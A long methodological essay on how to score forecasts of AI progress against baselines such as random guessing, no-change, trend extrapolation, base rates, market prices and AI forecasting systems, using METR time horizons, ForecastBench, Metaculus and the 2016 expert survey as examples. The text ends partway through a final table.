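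Each of these averages equals 0.25 plus the variance of the random picks, so the score gets worse as the guesses spread out. Someone who knows nothing therefore does best by answering "50 per cent" to every question, which scores 0.25. This is the hardest of the four values to beat and usually the fairest one to use. A forecaster who averages 0.30 has beaten all three kinds of random guessing but would have done better by answering "50 per cent" every time.

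A score of 0.357 is a useful baseline for surveys that ask for the years by which an event has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Levermore compared the 2016 forecasts with 0.25 and 0.33, but he rounded the probabilities to 10, 50 or 90 per cent, so a respondent who answered at random would have scored closer to 0.357.

Someone who picks at random among k options is right 1/k of the time, or one time in five for the five companies in the commentator's question. Scoring probabilities on such a question requires Brier's original formula, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome for each option and adds the squares. On a yes-or-no question, this formula counts the same error twice. A forecast of 80 per cent "yes" is also a forecast of 20 per cent "no", so if the answer is yes, it scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The worst possible score is 2.

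| Way of answering a yes-or-no question | Brier score | Brier score, doubled scale | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Any probability from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 10, 50 or 90 per cent at random | 0.357 | 0.713 | 1.03 |
| 0 or 100 per cent by coin flip | 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |

Readers of a published score need to know which scale it uses, because 0.4 is poor on the ordinary scale but respectable on the doubled one. The IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters used the doubled scale, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Its organisers scored every team's forecast daily, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

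On the doubled scale, a forecast that gives all k options equal probability scores 1 − 1/k, which is 0.667 for three options and 0.8 for five. Because this baseline rises with the number of options, a scorer who combines questions with different numbers of options has to calculate it for each question and then average.

A forecast can give the right answer some probability and still fail to beat these baselines. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents that replays world events, illustrates this with a question about which team would win the 2026 Super Bowl. A forecast gives 15 per cent to the Seattle Seahawks, who won, and 55 per cent to the Kansas City Chiefs. The squared gaps for those two teams, 0.7225 and 0.3025, already add up to more than 1, which is the score for giving no team any probability.

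Scoring also needs a rule for blank answers, or forecasters could improve their averages by skipping hard questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well language models forecast, fills in 50 per cent when a model doesn't answer a question generated from a dataset. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it fills in the crowd's forecast. Karger, Chen and colleagues admit that some people may find using the crowd's forecast too generous, since the crowd knows a good deal, but they didn't want to give an advantage to anyone who simply copied the market.

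### Rare events make chance easy to beat

Each of the four ways of guessing earns the same average score whether events are common or rare. They are therefore very weak baselines for rare events, because anyone who knows only that the events are rare can do far better.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the events in a set of questions happen. Someone who says 5 per cent every time gets (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 on the few that happen and 0.05² = 0.0025 on the rest. Her average is

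0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475

Always saying 0 per cent scores 0.05, which is nearly as good. Always saying 50 per cent still scores 0.25. An expert who scores 0.06 on these questions has less than a quarter of the error of someone who always says 50 per cent, but is less accurate than someone who always says 0 per cent.

If a share q of events happen, always forecasting q scores q × (1 − q), the best score any constant forecast can get. This score is 0.25 when half the events happen and falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. But nobody knows q until the questions have closed, so a fair base-rate baseline has to use a rate from earlier data.

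### The skill score

Skill scores express a forecaster's accuracy relative to a baseline. On the Brier scale, the formula is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score gives the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The expert who scored 0.06 has a skill score of 1 − 0.06/0.25 = 0.76 against the 50 per cent rule, and 1 − 0.06/0.0475 = −0.26 against the base rate. Both figures are correct, so a skill score means little unless its author also names the baseline.

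Gneiting and Raftery write that atmospheric scientists use skill scores because some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others. AI questions also vary in difficulty, and dividing a forecaster's error by a baseline's error helps to correct for that. The safest comparison is still between forecasters who answered exactly the same questions.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the rule behind them is proper. The problem is worst when a scorer calculates a skill score for each question and then averages them. Suppose the baseline for one question is 5 per cent and a forecaster believes the true chance is 20 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the scorer divides her Brier score by the baseline's, which is only 0.0025, so even a modest probability sharply lowers her skill score. She would get the best expected skill score by stating about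 0.07 per cent. This incentive fades as the number of questions grows if the scorer instead averages the forecaster's and the baseline's Brier scores over all questions first and divides once at the end.

### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and a standard formula separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

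To use it, the scorer groups a forecaster's answers by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall. Uncertainty is q × (1 − q), the score a forecaster would get by answering every question with the base rate, known only in hindsight. It depends only on the questions.

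Here is an invented set of twenty yes-or-no questions about AI milestones:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 10 | 6 | 60 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 2 | 20 per cent |

Eight of the twenty events happened, so q is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.24. The forecaster was well calibrated at 20 per cent but overconfident at 80, which gives a miscalibration of half of 0.2², or 0.02. The event rate in each group is 20 points from the overall rate of 40 per cent, so discrimination is 0.04. Her Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, which gives a skill score of 0.08 against the base rate. With no more knowledge of AI, she could have lowered her Brier score to 0.20 and doubled her skill score by saying 60 per cent instead of 80.

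A forecaster beats the base rate only if her discrimination is greater than her miscalibration, so good calibration alone is not enough. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one, while the other says 50 per cent every day. Both are well calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

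The split is much less reliable when there are few questions. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, point out that the standard method gives biased estimates. In the extreme case, a forecaster never states the same probability twice, so every group contains one question and its observed frequency is either 0 or 100 per cent. Her discrimination is then calculated as perfect and her whole Brier score is attributed to miscalibration, however good or bad she is. Scorers usually avoid this by rounding probabilities into wider groups, but the results then depend on where they set the boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice by merging neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

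Merkle and Hartman describe another problem that arises when questions cover unrelated topics. "Will a model reach 70 per cent?" and "Will every model stay below 70 per cent?" require the same knowledge, and an honest forecaster gets the same Brier score on either. But swapping the wording turns a "yes" into a "no", which changes the base rate and therefore all three parts of the split. Merkle and Hartman suggest repeating the calculation with the options relabelled in different ways and averaging the results.

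### The shuffle test

A simpler way to look for discrimination is to shuffle a forecaster's answers among the questions. In the invented example, the scorer would randomly reassign the ten answers of 80 per cent and the ten of 20 per cent to the twenty questions, then work out the Brier score. She would repeat this several thousand times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

The reason this works lies in another way of dividing the Brier score, which Yates published in 1982 and which Vieira (2026) sets out in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*:

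Brier score = variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes + (average forecast − average outcome)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how strongly high probabilities go together with events that happen. Shuffling keeps the averages and variances of the forecasts and outcomes the same. It changes only the covariance, which averages zero over many shuffles. General optimism or overconfidence affects the real and shuffled scores equally, so the difference between them comes entirely from matching the right answers to the right questions.

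In the example, the variances are 0.09 and 0.24 and the squared difference between the averages is 0.01, so the shuffled answers score 0.34 on average. The forecaster's real answers scored 0.22, but about one shuffle in twelve does at least as well, so twenty questions are too few to rule out luck.

Levermore reassigned the 2016 forecasts among the milestones only once, and a single shuffle can score unusually well or badly by chance. Meteorologists have used the same method to check their measures. *Using the SAL technique for spatial verification of cloud processes* (2016) randomly re-paired 400 forecasts with observations to test whether a technique for comparing cloud patterns could tell good forecasts from deliberately bad ones. With some settings, one of the technique's scores failed to distinguish them.

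A badly overconfident forecaster can pass the shuffle test by beating her own shuffled answers and still do worse than every sensible baseline. The shuffled answers in the example scored 0.34, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, because they were confident for no reason. The test also gives too much credit when the questions have very different deadlines. Anyone can guess that an event is more likely within thirty years than within three, and shuffling across those deadlines would count that guess as insight. Shuffling only among questions with similar deadlines fixes this.

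### Few questions that move together

A forecaster's average score depends partly on which questions the organiser asked. A scorer can estimate how much by resampling. If there are ten questions, she draws ten at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. She calculates the forecaster's average advantage over the baseline on those ten, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results show how much the advantage might have varied with different questions.

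This assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about AI benchmarks often aren't, because one strong model can raise the top scores on several benchmarks at once, as o3 did on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about whether AI will reach certain benchmark scores by the end of a year. Four are about coding, three about mathematics and three about using a computer. Within each group, the scores rise or stall together.

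| Family | Questions | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Advantage over always saying 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 80 per cent | All yes | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 70 per cent | All yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Computer use | 3 | 60 per cent | All no | 0.36 | −0.11 |

Her average Brier score is 0.151, which beats the baseline by 0.099. If the scorer resamples questions individually, the middle 95 per cent of the resulting margins run from about 0.01 to 0.18. The whole range is above zero, so she appears to have real skill.

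But she was in effect right twice and wrong once. To allow for that, the scorer draws whole families instead, three at a time. This gives only 27 equally likely draws, and the range now runs from −0.11 to 0.21. The forecaster does worse than the baseline in four of the 27. The evidence still favours her but no longer comes close to ruling out luck. With three families, even this range is rough, and it is probably too narrow because a model that is much better at coding is usually better at mathematics too. The shuffle test needs a similar correction, because shuffling single answers also treats related questions as independent.

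As a rule of thumb, n questions whose results have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.26, ten questions are equivalent to about three unrelated ones and a hundred to fewer than four, so adding more benchmarks to the same year's survey hardly helps. Asking again in other years helps more, because the outcomes then depend on different models and different surprises.

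More respondents can't make up for a shortage of outcomes. Averaging the answers of 2,778 researchers gives a precise estimate of what researchers think, but if they all forecast the same 32 milestones, the scorer has at most 32 outcomes to check their forecasts against.

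## Building no-change, trend and base-rate baselines

The expected score of a random answer depends only on the form of the question. No-change, trend and base-rate baselines use past data, so whoever builds them has to choose which data to include and how far back to go. Two careful people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether the same experts beat the baseline.

### Assuming no change

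For a question about a number, the no-change baseline repeats the latest value published before the forecasting deadline. That value should come from the source that will decide the question and follow the same measurement rules. For a question about whether an event will happen, the baseline gives a probability of zero. A scorer who uses the logarithmic score should replace zero with a small probability chosen beforehand, such as 1 per cent, to avoid an infinite penalty if the event happens.

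Many questions about AI ask for the best score so far, which normally can't fall. No change is then the lowest possible outcome, so a forecaster needs hardly any knowledge to beat a no-change baseline. If the starting value is s and the result is y, every forecast between s and 2y − s is closer to the result than s is. On OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, the best score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent in 2025, so that range ran from 24.5 to 120.7. Any forecast of improvement, even a perfect score, therefore beat the no-change baseline.

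A no-change forecast for a benchmark record is often exactly right for the next fortnight but rarely right for the next year, because records jump when companies release new models. An organiser can therefore weaken this baseline by setting later deadlines.

An out-of-date starting value also weakens the baseline, as happened when o3 came out in the middle of AI Digest's survey. Delays in measurement can have the same effect. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication may come much later. Meanwhile, forecasters who have read that a stronger model is out have an advantage over a baseline that uses only published results, even if they have no foresight.

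### Counting how often it has happened

To build a base-rate baseline, the scorer chooses a class of comparable cases and counts how many turned out "yes". One question in ForecastBench, the test of language models by Karger and colleagues, asks whether the number of protests in Niger will have risen at least 10 per cent above this month's value by a given date. If the number rose that much in 18 of the past 60 months, the baseline for next month is 30 per cent. ForecastBench asks such questions for eight dates between a week and ten years away, and the scorer has to count separately for each one because a rise in one month may disappear in the next.

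Most AI milestones have never happened before, so a plain count gives zero. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every year has the same unknown chance and begins by treating all values of that chance as equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance of at least one occurrence in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

One question put to the expert panel LEAP is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The prizes date from 2000, and AI solved none in the 26 years to the end of 2025. For the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, the rule therefore gives 15 ÷ 42, or 36 per cent. But few people would say that AI had a real chance in 2004. Starting the count in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, leaves three years without success and gives 15 ÷ 19, or 79 per cent. Changing the starting year moves the baseline by almost as much as the gap between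 the panel's optimists, at 81 per cent, and its sceptics, at 30 per cent.

Base rates work best when the process behind the events stays the same. They work badly when the cause is new, because the older data come from a different process and the few data points since the change contain almost no information. The organiser should name the reference class, the starting year and the formula when writing the question, and publish both baselines if two classes are equally reasonable.

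### Choosing a series and a window

A trend baseline requires a series of past values, a window that determines which of them to use, and a curve to extend. METR's time horizons show how much each choice matters. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent.

A baseline should use the same data series that will resolve the forecasting question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. Because METR has not measured every new model, some forecasters estimate horizons from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task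 that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that estimates made this way are 33 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon for OpenAI's own work, which he puts at 16 minutes after some adjustments. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. A baseline that used METR's chart to forecast real work at OpenAI would be very weak, and an expert could beat it just by knowing that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones.

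Even a single series can be revised. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would do a trend baseline a lot of harm if METR corrected the error after the starting value was set but before the result was measured, since the error would no longer affect both equally.

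The choice of window has a larger effect on a trend baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible faster doubling time at four months. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

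A trend fitted to a short window responds faster to changes of pace than one fitted to a long window, but it depends on a few models that may be badly measured, whereas a long window averages out such errors. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a 50 per cent horizon of 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those two points imply a doubling time of 3.4 months. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limits were. The doubling time would be 4.8 months if the horizon were 5 hours and 2.1 months if it were 66.

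Trends do sometimes seem to change speed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on easily measured tasks had become about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since around October 2025. A baseline fitted to earlier data would miss this change. But an analyst who sees the change and then starts the fitting window there is partly choosing the rule to fit the answer, so only results from later dates can test that rule fairly.

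### Straight lines and capped scores

A rising straight-line trend eventually passes 100 per cent, the maximum score on most benchmarks. If a score rises from 40 to 60 per cent in a year, the line reaches 80 per cent after one more year, 100 after two and 120 after three.

The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly near the top. One way to extend it is to use odds, the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.67 to 1.5. If the odds keep growing at that yearly rate, the score reaches 77 per cent after one more year, 88 after two and 94 after three.

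For low scores, the S-shaped curve predicts faster progress than the straight line. If a score has risen from 2 to 10 per cent in a year, the line gives 18 per cent for the following year, while the curve gives 38. An organiser could flatter the experts on a new, hard benchmark by using the line, and hardly anyone would object to such a simple rule. The difference also matters near the ceiling, which Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach within two years of release. Errors like those in FrontierMath can put the real ceiling below 100 per cent, so even the curve may be too high.

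Time horizons have no known ceiling. METR reports that steady doubling fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, even when they come at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted to models with horizons in the easier range could therefore overestimate later progress.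 So far, the measured trend has not slowed in the harder range. By Lee's figures, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, and faster after that.

Two series, three windows and two curves already make twelve possible baselines. Someone who chooses among them after seeing the results can often make the experts look either better or worse than the baseline. The organiser can prevent this by publishing the data, the cut-off date and the formula before the outcome is known. She can choose the formula by backtesting, which means applying each candidate to data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what followed. If she tests several formulas, she should report them all.

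### The time horizon at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) contains a forecast that makes a good test case. In spring 2026, when the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP's median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. There are 255 days between 20 April and 31 December, so a trend baseline with a doubling time of D days gives

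1.5 hours × 2^(255 ÷ D)

The published doubling times refer to the 50 per cent horizon, but METR says the trend at 80 per cent is very similar.

| Rule | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 1.5 hours |
| Pace since 2019, Kwa and colleagues | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Pace since 2019, METR's January 2026 figures | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Pace since 2023, same figures | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
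| Possible faster pace, METR in 2025 | 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| Pace since 2024, January 2026 figures | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median forecast matches the seven-month baseline almost exactly and is about half the four-month baseline. The match doesn't show that the experts extrapolated the trend, because some may have expected a slowdown and others a sudden jump. But anything they may know beyond the seven-month trend isn't visible in their median forecast.

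The forecasts also depend on the starting date. METR plots each model at its release date, whereas the calculation above starts from 20 April. If the leading model had come out two months earlier, starting from its release would raise the seven-month forecast to 4.2 hours and the four-month forecast to 9.0 hours.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had doubled in 18 days, so the no-change baseline was already half the actual figure, and the experts' year-end forecast was only 18 minutes higher than the new record. Naam's later chart puts the same model at four hours, which would already exceed the experts' forecast.

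For a quantity that grows by doubling, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. On that scale, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will be closer than the four-month baseline's 6.4 if the year ends below about 4.7 hours. If it ends at 4 hours, the experts will have missed by a quarter of a doubling and the baseline by two thirds. If it ends at 8 hours, the experts will have missed by one and a quarter doublings and the baseline by a third of one.

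METR had added no newer model to the chart by early September. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's work implies an index-based estimate of nearly nine hours for the autumn (33 times 16 minutes), which would favour the four-month rule, but an estimate from another index can't settle a question about METR's own measurements. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Whoever scores the LEAP forecast will have to decide whether results on the new tasks count, since the experts' starting value came from the old ones.

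Each of these baselines gives a single number, but a scorer can use past errors to turn it into a probability. Suppose a backtest showed that the four-month rule's errors at eight months ahead had a standard deviation of one doubling. Its forecast of 6.4 hours is 0.91 doublings above the experts' median of 3.4 hours, so if the errors were normally distributed, it would give an 82 per cent chance that the result exceeds that median. The scorer could then compare this probability directly with those the experts stated.

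### Mechanical forecasts that researchers have published

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicts benchmark scores. He used eleven model families covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. For each test, he fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and extended it to models trained with ten times as much compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, his forecasts of the average score were off by 6 percentage points on average, and his forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18. The average score is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

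Owen's method predicts what a model of a given size will score but not when a company will train one, so a forecast for a given date also needs a forecast of compute. The method also predates reasoning models such as o1, which improve their answers by using more computation when they respond.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Govind Pimpale, Axel Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. For its main forecasts, it extended the trend in Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers, and then converted the expected rating into a benchmark score. It predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It predicted only 54 per cent for agents whose developers had made little effort to get the best out of the model.

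The highest single-attempt score that a company announced in 2025 was 80.9 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The forecast of 87 was about 6 points too high, although the paper had said it might be too low because it left out the gains from longer reasoning. A no-change forecast from the December 2024 record of 62 per cent would have been about 19 points too low. The mechanical method removed about two thirds of that error, which makes it a strong baseline to compare with human experts. But this is a single outcome on one benchmark, which many companies were competing to improve on.

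### Copying the market price

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can also copy the forecast of people who do. On a prediction market, where traders bet on events, the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens serves as the crowd's probability. Because this price reflects what the traders know, beating it is stronger evidence of skill than beating the other baselines. The expert must add something to what the public already knows.

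Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its organisers show forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts, calculates how a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. On 3,175 questions with known outcomes, copying the price gave a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent.

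ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the market price scores about 71. The language models ForecastBench selected scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all their advantage over always answering 50 per cent therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

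Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. This comparison is slightly too harsh on the entries because it uses the market price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price on display. But when Dominus used the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard failed to beat it.

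Dominus found two exceptions worth taking seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. One is an AI system from the company Cassi, and the other is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, a skill score of 0.17. In the uncorrected test, luck alone would produce such a difference about 1 time in 60. That is reasonable evidence of skill, but the margin is small for such an accomplished group.

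An organiser can also weaken a market-price baseline by using a market with few traders, or strengthen it by taking the price a week after the experts answered. Including nearly settled questions also strengthens it. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was already within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, so forecasters had very little room to improve on it.

### Asking an AI forecasting system

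A person without expertise can now ask an AI system instead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models.

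The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just restate market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the results in *The Copier Line* show why the question matters.

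Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Its scores compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores since 2024:

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
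|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to distinguish from luck, but this doesn't prove they are equally accurate, because results vary a lot from question to question. Metaculus reported that the spring data were compatible with anything from a lead of about 5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 2 points for the bots. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so an organiser who wants an AI baseline has to name the system in advance.

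Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament, for the first time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Even so, AI systems now forecast general questions well enough that an expert who can't beat one adds little to what anyone can get with a subscription.

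An AI system's forecasts don't work as a baseline for old surveys. A model trained on text from 2025 may contain information about how a forecast made in 2016 turned out, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't remove it. For this reason, ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. To compare experts with an AI system and a market, a survey organiser has to save the system's answers and the market price on the day the experts reply.

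The results so far provide little evidence about forecasting AI progress in particular. ForecastBench's automatically generated questions draw on Wikipedia and on data about armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Metaculus (2026) includes questions about AI, but the team scores above combine them with questions about health, geopolitics and other subjects, so a system could match the professionals overall and still be poor at forecasting AI.

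Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some of the experts he consulted think this may be one big correlated error. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI. The institute's staff say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

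The blog's examples of failed forecasts include one from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Laplace's rule, applied to the 26 years without a success, gives 3.6 per cent for 2026, so the best forecasters were only 1.4 percentage points above the base rate.

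## Researchers' milestone forecasts, scored

Many older AI forecasts are single dates for human-level AI, given in books, articles and interviews. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). They could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. Experts disagreed widely, and both experts and laypeople most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

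AI Impacts later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even with correct data, the comparison could not have measured accuracy, because human-level AI had not arrived and so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong. The predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish a date and who may have been more excited about AI than their colleagues.

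The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers avoids both problems. Its organisers wrote to everyone who had published at two conferences and asked about 32 narrow tasks, some likely to be achieved within a few years.

### Ten milestones out of thirty-two

Levermore scored the survey in 2023. He estimated by eye that the median forecasts implied about nine milestones would be achieved by then, and he counted ten. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent and the 0.357 for picking at random among the survey's three probabilities.

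He then changed the forecasts to see whether they would have scored better. Making every date 1.5 times as distant gave a score of 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the body of his article. Bringing the dates closer by the same factor gave 0.29, and a single shuffle of the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31. He concluded that the experts had been "in general pretty accurate", and that the shuffle was slight evidence that they knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

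Levermore published the median dates and his verdict for every milestone, so anyone can redo the sums. The recalculated figures from here on are not his, though they use his verdicts. Under his rounding rule, the 32 forecasts fall into three groups:

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Achieved | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 per cent | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
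| 10 per cent | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.2125. A no-change baseline scores 0.3125, so the experts' error was about a third lower.

The experts did hardly any better than a constant forecast, however. Ten of the 32 milestones came true, or 31 per cent, and giving each one a 31 per cent chance would have scored 0.215. The experts' score was about 1 per cent better. The constant forecast has the advantage of hindsight, but it ignores the differences between tasks such as folding laundry and playing poker, which the experts were expected to understand well.

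The experts' advantage over shuffled forecasts is also less impressive than it looked. Levermore used a single shuffle, which happened to score poorly. About one in six shuffles scores as badly or worse. The average score over all possible shuffles is 0.267. The experts' real forecasts still beat that, but about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as they did. Of the eight milestones the experts gave at least an even chance, four came true, compared with six of the other 24. This difference is in the direction we would expect if the experts had some skill, but with so few milestones it could easily be luck.

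Levermore sums up the errors as faster progress than expected in text and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics. Experts gave at least even odds to four tasks that Levermore counts as not achieved: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The six achieved tasks that experts had given a 10 per cent chance were writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining moves in a game, and generating a new view of a scene from video.

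Large language models account for several of the successes, so the milestones aren't independent. Some of the failures may have occurred only because laboratories lost interest in the games.

### What the rounding hides

Levermore warns that his rounding makes the experts look worse than they were. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a fuller method, which fits a continuous probability curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. This method requires the individual answers. A scorer who has only the medians can draw straight lines between the dates, from zero probability at the time of the survey up to 90 per cent.

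Using straight lines instead of Levermore's rounding brings the expected number of milestones much closer to the actual number. His rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 milestones, while the straight-line probabilities add up to 9.2, which agrees with his estimate by eye. Yet the Brier score barely changes, and if anything gets slightly worse, because rounding down had improved the experts' score on some milestones and worsened it on others. It helped them on Angry Birds, for example, where their dates imply a probability of 80 per cent, which Levermore had rounded down to 50.

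| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated with his rounding | Recalculated with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates as given | 0.21 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
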